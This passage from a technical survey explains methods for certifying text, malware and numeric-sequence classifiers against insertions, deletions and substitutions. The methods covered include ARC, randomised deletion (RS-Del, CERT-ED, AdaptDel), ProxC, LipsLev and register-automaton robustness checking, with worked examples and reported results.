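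ARC keeps a set of hidden states for each combination of edited prefix length, length of the original prefix it came from, and number of times each transformation has been used. It builds these sets from earlier ones in two ways. If the last word is unchanged, ARC takes the states for prefixes one word shorter and runs one LSTM step. If a transformation has just replaced s words with t words, ARC goes back s words in the original and t words in the edited text, takes the states with one fewer use of that transformation, and runs the LSTM on the replacement. These two cases correspond to the matches and edits of the neighbourhood automaton.

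If deletion and substitution may each occur at most once in "to the movie", there are nine possible texts, including the original. ARC groups their final states into four sets: no edit, one deletion, one substitution, and one of each. For the prefix "to the" with one deletion, the set contains the state after reading "the" and the state after reading "to". ARC encloses each set in a box, so the network processes each later word once per box, however many texts the box covers.

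The savings increase with the number of permitted edits. Suppose a text has 100 words, of which 20 can be deleted and 30 others have two synonyms each. With up to two deletions and two substitutions, there can be 380,011 edited texts. But there are only nine combinations of edit counts, so about 900 boxes are enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of LSTM steps grows linearly with the length of the text. It also grows with the product of the limits on how many times each transformation can be used, so a long list of transformations with large limits would require a lot of computation.

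ARC limits each transformation separately, whereas a Levenshtein ball has one limit on the total number of edits. ARC's transformations must also apply to separate parts of the original text, so inserting several words at the same place would require a transformation written for that purpose. Its advantage is that the user can exclude edits that change the meaning, such as deleting "not".

ARC certifies one input at a time. To extend it to a regular language L, we can replace the position in the original text with a state q of the automaton for L and compute a fixed point for the automaton's loops. This again gives boxes on (q, j).

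Zhang and colleagues also use ARC during training to compute an upper bound on the worst loss over all permitted edits. Reducing this bound encourages the network to be robust and to have boxes narrow enough to prove it. They report that the resulting models have high certified accuracy and are more robust to combinations of transformations than models trained with existing methods. A network already trained in the ordinary way is harder to certify, because nothing in its training kept the boxes narrow.

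### Why a certificate for embeddings differs

A text network usually represents each letter of its alphabet by a learned vector, called an embedding, and many verifiers for sequence networks perturb these vectors instead of the letters. *POPQORN*, a method for LSTMs and related networks described in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), bounds each label's score over all inputs within a given distance of the original vectors. It certifies a label if the lower bound on its score exceeds the upper bounds on all the others. Cert-RNN (2021) does something similar with zonotopes.

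The one-number network shows how certifying against numerical changes to the inputs differs from certifying against substitutions. It represents a by 1 and b by −1. If each of the three inputs in aaa may move by up to ε, the final value is at least 3 − 3ε, so the label is safe up to ε = 1. But b is at distance 2 from a, so the certificate at ε = 1 covers no word except aaa. At ε = 2 the region includes b at every position, and the lower bound drops to −3. The verifier then fails to certify aaa, even though no single substitution changes the label.

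We could let only one input move by 2 at a time, which gives the correct lower bound of 1. But such a region leaves out all insertions and deletions, and for five substitutions in a word of 50 letters, there are 2,118,760 ways to choose the positions. With the edit count in (q, j), we don't need to check each choice separately.

The difficulty remains with learned embeddings. Words used in similar contexts often have nearby vectors, so a small region may contain a few synonyms, but it may also contain antonyms such as "good" and "bad". The replacements the certificate covers then depend on how the embeddings were trained, when they should depend on which edits preserve the true label.

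The techniques for bounding the network are still useful for edits. For example, POPQORN uses planes to bound the products inside an LSTM, and these planes could replace interval arithmetic when propagating hidden states through the neighbourhood automaton.

This is harder for transformers, because a transformer's vector at one position can depend on the vectors at all the others, so there is no hidden state of fixed size to store at each (q, j). According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, transformers remain largely out of reach of formal verification, despite substantial progress on networks without recurrence or attention. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) address this problem. To cover a Levenshtein ball, a verifier designed for a fixed number of input vectors would have to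 handle each of the 2r + 1 possible lengths separately, because one insertion adds a vector and may change the attention weights at every position.

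## Certificates for the edit ball around a single input

Bounding the hidden state works poorly for transformers, and for any network whose training did not keep the bounds narrow. Randomised deletion and Lipschitz bounds avoid this problem by certifying one input at a time, without an automaton. Both rely on a classifier whose output changes only slightly with each edit. If the classifier favours one label for the input by a large enough margin, every word in the surrounding Levenshtein ball must get the same label as the input.

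### Voting on randomly shortened words

*RS-Del* turns any classifier (the base classifier) into a new one (the smoothed classifier) by voting. To classify a word, it deletes each letter independently with probability p, runs the base classifier on what is left, and counts the labels over many repetitions. The smoothed classifier's vote for a label is the probability that the base classifier gives that label to a randomly shortened copy of the word. With two labels, the smoothed classifier normally picks the one with more than half the vote.

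Computing the vote exactly would require checking all 2ⁿ ways to delete letters from a word of length n. The method instead draws a sample and computes a lower bound μ that is correct with probability at least 1 − α. For example, if 299 shortened copies all get the same label, μ is 0.99 at α = 0.05.

The smoothing only deletes letters, but the certificate also covers insertions and substitutions. Suppose an attacker changes aba to abb. If the random deletion removes the last letter of each word, only the letters of ab can remain in either case, so the change has no effect. At p = 0.9, this happens nine times out of ten. The proof applies this idea to the longest common subsequence of the two words, which is the longest word obtainable from both by deleting letters.

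Let x be the original word, with length n, and v an edited version with length m. Let z be a longest common subsequence, with length ℓ, and pick one copy of z inside each word. Random deletion removes every letter of x outside this copy with probability p^(n−ℓ). When it does, the remaining word has the same distribution as if the deletion had started from z. Let s be the vote of z for the label of x. The other cases contribute at most 1 − p^(n−ℓ) to the vote of x, so

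μ ≤ p^(n−ℓ)·s + 1 − p^(n−ℓ).

The same argument for v shows that its vote for this label is at least p^(m−ℓ)·s. Combining the two inequalities eliminates s:

vote of v ≥ p^(m−n)·(μ − 1 + p^(n−ℓ)).

If the attacker makes r substitutions, then m = n and ℓ is at least n − r, so the vote is at least μ − 1 + p^r. With r insertions the bound is p^r·μ, and with r deletions it is 1 − (1 − μ)/p^r. Neither is below the bound for substitutions as long as that bound is positive, and the same holds for any mixture of r edits. Substitutions are therefore the worst case. The label is safe if μ − 1 + p^r is at least the decision threshold ν, so the certified radius is

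⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋.

For μ = 0.99 and ν = 0.5, the radius is 6 at p = 0.9 and 134 at p = 0.995. An attacker who can only delete letters is much weaker. In that case the radii are 37 and 780. (The table of radii in *RS-Del* lists this case under insertions, because it counts the edits that lead from the altered word back to the original.)

### What smoothing does to the classifier

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which may behave very differently from the base classifier. For example, suppose the base is the counting classifier and p = 0.9. Every shortened copy of aaa is empty or consists only of a's, so all the votes are positive and μ is exactly 1. The certified radius is therefore 6, although two substitutions are enough to change the counting classifier's prediction.

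The smoothed classifier achieves this by deleting most of its input. It labels abb positive with a vote of 0.828, since the deletion usually removes all three letters and the empty word counts as a tie. It also labels a word of six b's positive, because all six are deleted with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. This word is six edits from aaa. With a seventh b the vote drops to 0.48 and the label becomes negative, so the certified radius of aaa is exact. However, the smoothed classifier mislabels every word consisting of one to six b's.

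Smoothing is useful only if the few letters that remain still determine the correct label. This is more likely for long inputs. Training the base classifier on shortened copies also helps it learn to classify fragments.

The proof concerns the exact vote, but a user can only estimate that vote by sampling. With μ = 0.99, p = 0.995 and 134 edits, the proof guarantees the edited word a vote of only about 50.1%. If the true vote is that low, the wrong label will win among 1,000 sampled copies almost half the time. The procedure in *RS-Del* abstains when the sample shows no clear enough majority, so an attacker may still be able to force an abstention.

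### The malware study

*RS-Del* tests the method on MalConv, a convolutional network that reads Windows programs as sequences of bytes. On the Sleipnir2 dataset, the smoothed detector reached a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, meaning that for 91% of the test files it gave the correct label and had a certificate covering every way to insert, delete or substitute up to 128 bytes. Each certificate took a few thousand runs of the network, whereas checking every word in the ball would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs.

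For a sense of scale, the study ran a set of industry detection rules on a second collection of programs. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could evade most of these rules with a change of that size.

The table gives the results on Sleipnir2 for several deletion rates. The last column is the radius that a unanimous vote would give. It is calculated from the formula with ν = 0.5 and μ = 1, not taken from the study.

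| Deletion rate | Accuracy on unedited files | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| no smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median radius is at or just below the maximum at every deletion rate, so the votes on a typical file must be almost unanimous. The only way to certify many more edits at this threshold is to delete more of the file. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a program of 250,000 bytes shrinks to about 1,250 bytes, and accuracy on unedited files is 2.4 percentage points below that of the unsmoothed network. At 99.9%, it is 15 points below.

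Smoothing reduced accuracy more on the second collection, VTFeed. The unsmoothed network again scored 98.9%, but accuracy fell to 92.1% at a deletion rate of 97% and to 86.9% at 99%, where the median radius was 68 bytes. The radii are small relative to the files. The median radius of 137 bytes on Sleipnir2 is about 0.06% of a file's length.

A detector can favour one class by changing the threshold. Attackers want harmful files to look harmless, and have little reason to make harmless files look harmful. The study raised the median radius of harmful files to as much as 582 bytes, at the same deletion rate and accuracy, by lowering the threshold for "malicious". Under the formula, a radius of 582 at p = 0.995 is possible only if about 5% of the votes are enough to call a file malicious. A harmless file then needs about 95% of the votes to pass, so its radius can't exceed 11 bytes.

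The study also ran six published attacks, with no limit on the number of edits. The smoothed detector had the lowest attack success rate for four of them, even though most of the attacks made far more edits than the certificates cover. This is evidence of robustness outside the certified radius, but a stronger attack could overturn it.

Gibert (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, proposes a deterministic alternative for malware detection. The detector processes a file in chunks and is designed so that injected content fills a whole number of chunks and leaves the others unchanged. The certificate covers an adversarial patch of a given size and also covers inserted content. It suits attacks that add a block of bytes, whereas a Levenshtein certificate also covers edits scattered throughout the file.

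### From malware to text

Huang and colleagues adapted randomised deletion to text with CERT-ED, where one edit inserts, deletes or replaces a whole English word. The base classifier is RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. The method needs only the classifier's labels, so it avoids the difficulty of bounding hidden states through attention layers.

They present CERT-ED as an extension from two classes to several. The theorem in *RS-Del* already allowed more than two classes, but the winning class had to keep at least half the vote. CERT-ED also uses an upper bound μ′ on the vote of the runner-up. After r edits, the winner has at least μ − 1 + p^r and the runner-up at most μ′ + 1 − p^r. The winner stays ahead if the first number is at least the second, which gives the radius

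⌊log((2 + μ′ − μ)/2) / log p⌋.

If a news article gets 60% of the votes for "sport" and at most 10% for any other topic, the radius at p = 0.9 is 2, while the older formula gives 1. The formulas agree when there are two classes, because μ′ is then 1 − μ.

The experiments compare CERT-ED with RanMASK, which hides random words behind a mask symbol and certifies robustness only to substitutions. Both methods use 1,000 samples to choose the label and 4,000 to compute the radius, with α = 0.05.

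| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy without smoothing | RanMASK: accuracy, median radius | CERT-ED: accuracy, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 94.84% | 93.91%, 2 | 93.33%, 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 93.47% | 86.87%, 2 | 88.26%, 2 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 98.02% | 97.65%, 6 | 97.81%, 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.16% | 97.91%, 6 | 98.28%, 6 |
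| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 94.22% | 90.10%, 7 | 92.07%, 8 |

CERT-ED was more accurate than RanMASK on all four datasets with longer texts. Even where the median radii are equal, its certificate covers more texts, because a Levenshtein ball contains the Hamming ball of the same radius. Huang and colleagues count the texts in each certified ball. On SatNews, the median count is at least 10⁵⁴ for CERT-ED and about 10⁴⁷ for RanMASK. These counts include every sequence of vocabulary items in the ball, so nearly all of the texts are gibberish that an attacker would have no reason to submit.

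Some recent certificates still cover only substitutions. *CluCERT* (2025) gives one for text classifiers based on large language models, and *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) gives one for models that analyse program code. Neither covers the insertion of even one word, however large the certified radius.

### Deletion rates that depend on length

A deletion rate of 90% leaves about 100 words of a 1,000-word article, but only two words of a 20-word message. *AdaptDel* therefore increases the rate with length. In its experiments, the deletion rate for a text of n words is the larger of a minimum rate and 1 − k/n, so a long text keeps k words on average. The method sets k so that texts of average length have the same rate as before this adjustment.

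For example, if the average text has 230 words and the minimum rate is 90%, k is 23. A text of 1,000 words then has a rate of 97.7%, which raises the largest possible radius against substitutions from 6 to 29.

The earlier proof no longer works, because an insertion or deletion changes the length of the text and hence the deletion rate. Suppose an attacker inserts a word and random deletion then removes it. If the rate were fixed, the remainder of the edited text would have the same distribution as the remainder of the original. But the longer text has a slightly higher deletion rate, which makes short remainders more likely. If the votes for the correct label come mainly from long remainders, the edited text would lose more of those votes than the old formula allows.

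The new proof assumes the worst case for where these votes come from. It ranks the remainders by how much probability they lose and assigns the correct label first to those that lose the most, until the known vote is used up. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which items of different weights and values fill a fixed capacity. The resulting bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their common subsequence, so the certifier can check every combination of insertion, deletion and substitution counts (66 at radius 10) instead of every edited text.

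A variant called AdaptDel+ sorts texts into groups by length and uses the training data to find a good value of k for each group. On four text datasets, the two methods increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average over the earlier methods, with the largest gains on long texts. Accuracy on unedited text was at most 2% lower.

*AdaptDel* also reports that the median number of texts in a certified ball rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED results for spam, a radius of 6 corresponds to about 10³⁹ texts, or more than six orders of magnitude per edit. At that rate, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only about five more edited words.

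### Replacing the vote with a cheaper test

With the settings in these text experiments, certifying one input takes 5,000 runs of a transformer. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of this work with a proxy called ProxC. They run the full certificate on a calibration set of ordinary inputs to find those it cannot certify. They then set a threshold that the classifier's scores on noisy copies of those inputs rarely exceed, with a correction for possible attacks. To certify a new input, ProxC makes one noisy copy and checks whether its score is above the threshold. Choosing the label still takes a vote over about 50 runs.

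The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. It limits how often, on average over future inputs, the proxy approves an input whose label an attacker has changed. Any individual approval may be wrong, and the rate of wrong approvals may exceed the limit for a particular class or type of text.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested ProxC on AG-News with CERT-ED as the full certificate. CERT-ED certified 89.3% of the texts at radius 1, and ProxC approved 70.7% against one insertion. At radius 3 the figures were 61.8% and 23.9%, and at radius 5 they were 14.6% and 4.5%. The default limit on false approvals is 5% of all inputs, so at radius 5 ProxC would satisfy it even if every approval were wrong. An ε larger than the probability of the whole neighbourhood has the same weakness. The limit is much more informative at small radii, where ProxC approves most inputs.

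### Bounding the change per edit

A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between its inputs. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method that computes such a multiple for text classifiers, with distance measured in edits. Let g be the margin, the score of the winning class minus the score of another class. If each edit changes g by at most G, the winner stays ahead of that class for ⌊g/G⌋ edits. The certified radius is the smallest such number over the other classes. Once G is known, computing the radius takes one run of the network and no sampling.

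For example, the counting classifier scores a word by its surplus of a's over b's. One edit changes the score by at most 2, so G = 2. The word aⁿ has score n and certified radius ⌊n/2⌋, which is exactly the largest number of edits that cannot change its label.

LipsLev applies to convolutional networks that compute a vector at each position of the window and add these vectors up. A final layer turns the sum into a score for each class. Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound the whole network by bounding each layer and multiplying the results. The Levenshtein distance only compares sequences of letters, but the layers inside the network produce sequences of vectors, so the layer bounds use the ERP distance, an edit distance for sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them.

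The bound for each layer follows from what one edit can do:

- **Embedding.** Each letter has a vector. One edit costs at most the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater.
- **Convolution.** With a window of width q, each vector appears in q windows, multiplied by a different weight matrix in each. A change in one vector can therefore grow by at most the sum of the norms of these q matrices. The ReLU function that follows replaces negative numbers by 0, which cannot increase the distance.
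- **Sum and output.** Adding up the vectors removes their order, so the shift caused by an insertion does not matter. The margin then changes by at most the change in the sum times the norm of the difference between the two classes' weights.

In an ordinary network, the product of these bounds is too large to certify anything. On SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews, one normally trained network had an accuracy of 89.0% and a bound of about 2,850 per edit, and LipsLev certified none of its answers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its own bound during training, which keeps G at or below 1. For networks trained this way, LipsLev certified 7% to 11% of the reviews at distance 1, but accuracy was only 63% to 67%, compared with 55.7% for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

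The main experiments use character-level networks with a single convolutional layer. At distance 1, checking every edited text gives the exact share of texts that are correctly classified and robust, which shows how many of them LipsLev fails to certify. The table gives results for one network type per dataset, as percentages.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Exactly robust at distance 1 | LipsLev at distance 1 | LipsLev at distance 2 |
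|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 1.83 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 75.33 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 5.90 |

On AG-News, LipsLev certifies about five eighths of the texts that are robust at distance 1. On Fake-News it certifies nearly all the robust texts, though this result comes from only 50 texts. The certified texts were longer on average than the others, probably because one character matters less in a long text.

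LipsLev took 1 to 17 milliseconds per text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that it is four to seven orders of magnitude faster than checking every edited text, but the average times they list make it about 900 to 140,000 times faster. At distance 2, that exhaustive check was too slow to run.

Two overviews, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), present LipsLev as the way to extend Lipschitz certificates to text, and *Lipschitz Thinking* calls it a first step. LipsLev is difficult to extend to transformers because their tokenisers can turn one character edit into many token edits, and because ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz bound.

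LipsLev's radius counts character edits and CERT-ED's counts word edits, so the two are not comparable. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that, at a noise level of 0.1, changes to whole words altered a model's input token sequence by about a tenth of its length, while changes to characters altered it by 66% to 86%. The base classifiers differ too. CERT-ED's accuracy on AG-News is 93.33%, against 74.80% for LipsLev, but much of the difference comes from CERT-ED's use of a large pretrained transformer that LipsLev cannot certify.

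### How the guarantees compare

The surrogate check, PDV, can also return "robust" for a single word, but the verdict means something different.

| Method | Inputs covered | Exceptions allowed | Risk from sampling | Classifier covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDV | a regular language L, possibly infinite | adversarial examples of total probability below ε | γ | any, unchanged |
| Randomised deletion | one word | none | α per word | the smoothed classifier |
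| ProxC | one word | a set share of future inputs, on average | included in that average | the smoothed classifier |
| LipsLev | one word | none | none | convolutional networks |

The third column matters most when an attacker searches the ball for a single word on which the classifier errs. PDV can return "robust" even when the classifier errs on almost every word in the ball around a long input, whereas a valid certificate from randomised deletion or LipsLev rules out an error on any word in the ball.

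α is also much easier to reduce than ε. The number of samples needed for a given μ grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, while the number of random words that PDV needs is at least proportional to 1/ε. If 4,000 votes are unanimous, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 reduces μ from 0.9993 to 0.9983, and the radius at p = 0.9 remains 6. But α applies to each input separately, so α = 0.05 allows up to 380 invalid certificates on average for the 7,600 test texts in AG-News.

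These certificates cannot replace PDV when L is infinite. Randomised deletion needs a new sample for every word, so it could never finish certifying the web shop's log format. A Lipschitz bound may avoid this problem. If every edit changes the score by at most G, and every word of L has a score at least r·G above the threshold, the classifier is robust on all of L at radius r. For the counting classifier and L = {aⁿ : n ≥ 3}, the lowest score is 3 and G is 2, which gives the correct radius of 1. This approach still requires proving a lower bound on the score over infinitely many words, for instance with boxes on the states of the automaton for L, but the boxes would not have to track edits because G already accounts for them.

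## Numeric sequences and register automata

The neighbourhood automaton needs transitions, and L* needs table rows, for every letter, so both require a finite alphabet. Share prices and sensor readings are numbers, which form an infinite alphabet. Edit distance also does not depend on how much a number changes. Changing a price from 100 to 100.01 is one substitution, and so is changing it to 5, so even a ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many sequences, some of them very unlike the original.

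A common workaround is to round the numbers to a few levels. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019), which works with finite alphabets, argues that rounding usually loses little precision. But if 1.1 and 1.2 round to the same level, an automaton can no longer distinguish a rise between them from a fall. Symbolic automata, for which *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (2015) adapts L*, use fixed constants to divide the alphabet into finitely many classes. They can test whether a price is above 100, but not whether it is above yesterday's price.

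### Automata that store numbers

A register automaton is a finite automaton with k registers, each of which holds one number. Every transition has a guard, which compares the current input value with registers or constants, and an assignment, which can copy the current input value, a constant or another register into a register. The automaton is a deterministic register automaton (DRA) if at most one guard can hold at a time. If no guard holds, the automaton rejects. Hong and colleagues use rational numbers and start every register at 0.

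A DRA for "each value exceeds the last" needs two states and one register r. In the start state, it stores the first value in r and moves to the second state, which is final. The only transition from the second state has the guard "current value > r", stores the new value in r, and returns to the same state. The DRA accepts 1, 3, 4 but rejects 1, 3, 3 because the guard fails at the second 3.

Many register automata can only test whether values are equal. In an example from *Active Learning for Deterministic Bottom-up Nominal Tree Automata* (2022), such an automaton accepts both 2, 5, 6, 2 and 8, 1, 3, 8, because only the pattern of repeated values matters. Detecting trends also requires testing which of two values is larger, as the automata in *Relating timed and register automata* (2010) can do.

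The guards must stay this simple. *The single-use restriction for register automata and transducers over infinite alphabets* (2024) points out that with arbitrary transition functions, the automata could recognise every language, including the set of words of prime length. A DRA cannot count, because it can only compare and copy values. If we encode a as 0 and b as 1, its registers can hold only 0, 1 and the automaton's own constants, so it has finitely many configurations and is equivalent to a DFA. Therefore, no DRA can recognise the language of the counting classifier.

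Hong and colleagues give a stock-market example, a DRA for "higher highs and higher lows". Its three registers hold the last trough, the last peak and the previous price. It labels a stretch of the S&P 500 share index from February 2024 and another from June 2024 as uptrends. Small drops in the final price don't change the February label, but even a slight drop can change the June label.

### Five distances

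Hong and colleagues define distances using a register automaton with accumulator (RAA). It has one reading head on the original sequence v and another on the altered sequence w. Each transition moves one or both heads and adds a non-negative amount to a running total. This amount is a linear expression in the two current values. An RAA may have several runs on the same pair, and the distance is the smallest total among them.

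The table applies their five distances to v = 1, 3, 4 and the DRA for increasing sequences. The first three distances are infinite if the lengths differ.

| Distance | What it adds up | A closest rejected sequence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-letter | the change in the final value; no other value may change | 1, 3, 3 | 1 |
| Manhattan | the changes at all positions | 1, 3, 3 | 1 |
| Hamming | the number of changed values | 1, 3, 0 | 1 |
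| Edit | insertions, deletions and substitutions | 1, 3, 4, 0 | 1 |
| Dynamic time warping (DTW) | the differences that remain after stretching | 1, 3, 3, 4 | 0 |

DTW matches the two sequences in order, and one value may match several neighbouring values of the other sequence. A series is therefore similar to a faster or slower copy of itself. In the last row, both 3s match the single 3 in v, so the distance is 0.

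DTW is not a metric, since different sequences can be at distance 0. It also violates the triangle inequality. The sequence (0) is at distance 1 from (1), which is at distance 0 from (1, 1, 1), but (0) is at distance 3 from (1, 1, 1).

### Robustness as a shortest path

A DRA is δ-robust at a sequence v that it accepts if it also accepts every sequence at distance less than δ from v. The checker computes the distance from v to the nearest rejected sequence and compares it with δ:

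1. Complement the DRA in the same way as a DFA, after adding a dead state for missing transitions.
2. Run the complement on w while the RAA reads v and w. An accepting run of this product turns v into a rejected sequence, and the accumulator gives the cost.
3. Restrict the values in w to a finite set C. It contains 0, the values in v, the constants in the two automata, and a lower and upper limit, −α and α.
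4. Build a graph whose vertices record the state, the position in v, the registers and the current value of w. The costs are the edge lengths, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds a shortest path to a final state.

Without step 3, the graph would be infinite. To see why C is enough, note that once the order of transitions is fixed, the cost is a linear function of the values in w, and the guards are comparisons that define a region with flat sides. If the region is bounded, a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, where every value in w equals a member of C. If some value did not, we could move it, together with any values tied to it, slightly up or down without leaving the region, so the point would not be a corner.

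For v = 1, 3, 4 with the Manhattan distance and δ = 1, the formula for the limits gives α = 6, so C is {−6, 0, 1, 3, 4, 6}. The path for 1, 3, 3 has length 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, as does the path for 1, 4, 4. No path is shorter, because a rejected sequence must close one of the gaps between neighbouring values, and the smallest gap is 1. The sequence 1, 3.5, 3.5 is also at distance 1 from v, but the checker can ignore it. The DRA is therefore robust at v for δ = 1 but not for δ = 1.1, where 1, 3, 3 is a counterexample.

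With strict comparisons, there may be no minimum cost. If the DRA accepts all sequences that never fall, a rejected sequence must fall somewhere, as in 1, 3, 2.99, which has cost 1.01. The cost can be arbitrarily close to 1 but cannot equal it. The graph therefore also records infinitesimal shifts above or below the values in C. The shortest path still has length 1, and the checker can turn it into a real-valued counterexample whose cost is as close to 1 as required.

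The graph has on the order of |v|·|Q|·|C|^(k+1) vertices, where Q is the set of states and k the number of registers. The running time is polynomial for fixed k but exponential in k. If v has 100 different values, each extra register multiplies the number of vertices by more than 100. Hong and colleagues expect that no method will be polynomial in k as well, because the check can also be used to decide whether a DRA accepts any sequence at all. That problem is PSPACE-complete when k is part of the input.

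The search does not limit the length of w. Under DTW, a counterexample can be much longer than v, so a verifier that fixes the number of inputs in advance can miss it.

### Learning a register automaton from a network

The checker analyses a DRA, so checking a neural network again requires a surrogate. RALib, the learning tool used in *Scalable Tree-based Register Automata Learning* (2024), extends the L* approach to registers. It queries one representative next value for each way that a value can compare with the registers, rather than every possible value.

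Hong and colleagues instead search at random. They fix the numbers of states, registers and constants, and score each candidate DRA by its accuracy on 738 labelled sequences. The search changes a few transitions or final states at a time. It keeps changes that don't lower the score and occasionally accepts one that does, which helps it escape dead ends. This technique, simulated annealing, carries no guarantee of its own, so each candidate goes through a validation round:

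1. Draw 600 new sequences from a reference distribution and count those on which the DRA and the network disagree.
2. For each sequence on which they agree, use the checker to look for a sequence within δ that changes the DRA's label.
3. Run the network on any sequence found. If the network's label changes too, report "non-robust". If not, add the sequence to the training data.
4. If there were at most 30 disagreements and step 2 found nothing, accept the DRA. Otherwise, learn a new one, for up to ten rounds.

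Like PDV, the loop uses only the network's labels and reports a counterexample only after the network has confirmed it.

### What the network inherits

Acceptance guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the DRA both gives the network's label and is δ-robust on at least 89.5% of sequences from the reference distribution. These figures assume the settings from the experiments and a 5% risk for each of the guarantee's two parts.

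Only the agreement in labels carries over to the network. Hong and colleagues point out that the network may still change its label where the DRA does not. Suppose a network accepts the increasing sequences, except those with a value between 2.499 and 2.501. Random sequences may rarely contain such a value, so the DRA for increasing sequences passes validation. This DRA is robust at the sequence 1, 3, 4 for δ = 1 under the Manhattan distance, but the network rejects the sequence 1, 2.5, 4, which is at distance 0.5.

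We can still derive a bound like PDV's. If the DRA is robust at v and gives v the same label as the network, then the DRA and the network disagree on every adversarial example for the network near v. With these settings, the sequences on which they disagree have a total probability of at most 10%, so the adversarial examples do too. As with PDV, this bound is uninformative if the whole ball around v has a probability below 10%, as the ball around a single sequence usually does.

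The 90% confidence applies to a single round. As in PDV, the risks of repeated tests add up, so ten rounds could leave no guarantee. Hong and colleagues describe how to fix this with a stricter test in every round, which would take 1,060 sequences instead of the 600 they used.

### One sequence instead of a language

For numeric sequences, a DRA replaces the finite-alphabet method's DFA as surrogate, an RAA replaces the automaton that counts edits, and a shortest-path computation replaces the search for a word that two automata both accept. The regular language L has no counterpart. The finite-alphabet method builds its neighbourhood automaton from an automaton for L, whereas the checker builds its graph from the positions and values of one sequence v, so each certificate covers only v.

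Describing a suitable set of inputs would also be difficult. The set of all increasing sequences is not robust for any δ above 0 under the Manhattan distance, because the gaps between values can be arbitrarily small. The set of sequences that rise by at least 1 at every step is robust for δ = 1, but no DRA recognises it, because a guard can compare the current value with r but not with r + 1.

### Experiments on recurrent networks and transformers

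In the 2026 revision of their paper, Hong and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on each of 19 tasks. Seven were Tomita-style languages with a and b encoded as numbers, eleven were trend patterns such as "strictly increasing" or "two peaks", and the last was recognising the digit 1 in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using the average brightness of each image row. The LSTMs had two to four layers and the transformers two to six. All the networks reached at least 97.75% accuracy.

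Small DRAs, with two to six states and one or two registers, were enough for most tasks. They reached at least 99.4% accuracy on 17 of the 18 artificial languages and 95.37% on MNIST. The exception was a language about even letter counts, where simulated annealing got stuck at 79.0% accuracy. RALib, which had the advantage of querying the true language rather than a network, learned that language exactly in 4 seconds but failed on the three trend patterns that needed two registers.

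The whole loop ran 190 times across five distances. The radius δ was 1 for the last-letter, Manhattan and DTW distances, and 1.5 for Hamming and edit distance, which allows one edit.

| Distance | Robust | Non-robust | Inconclusive | Cost of confirmed counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-letter | 21 | 14 | 3 | 0.0625 |
| Manhattan | 15 | 19 | 4 | 0.011–0.106 |
| Hamming | 2 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
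| Edit | 0 | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| DTW | 0 | 38 | 0 | 0–0.083 |

Not all 142 "non-robust" verdicts are necessarily mistakes by the networks, because one edit can turn an increasing sequence into one that is not increasing, and an accurate network has to change its label. Under DTW, repeating a value breaks the pattern but leaves the distance at 0, so no strictly increasing sequence is robust for any δ. In 26 of the 38 DTW runs, the counterexample was at distance 0. Hong and colleagues describe a possible remedy, which sets the distance to infinity unless both sequences belong to chosen register-automaton languages. The 2021 PDV experiments used a similar restriction for c(a+b)\*c, but none of the five distances here includes it.

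Some "robust" verdicts are also hard to interpret. Both such verdicts under the Hamming distance were for the language of words with an odd number of a's followed by an even number of b's. Changing one a to b removes any such word from the language, so an accurate network should not be robust there. The verdicts may have occurred because accepted words were rare in the validation samples. A DRA that rejects everything is stable, and it passes if the network accepts at most 30 of the 600 sequences. On MNIST, both networks passed only under the last-letter distance, which changes only the bottom row of the image, and that row is usually blank.

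The accepted DRAs agreed with their networks on a median of 99.6% of the validation sequences. Step 3 of the loop is still essential, because the runs that reached a verdict produced 1,837 spurious counterexamples, which changed the DRA's label but not the network's.

Learning took 92.0% of the running time and checking took 2.8%. In a separate scaling test, learning time rose from 6 to 1,029 seconds as the number of registers grew from two to six, while checking a sequence never took more than 11 seconds. That test used only the last-letter distance, which is the easiest case for the checker because only one value can change.
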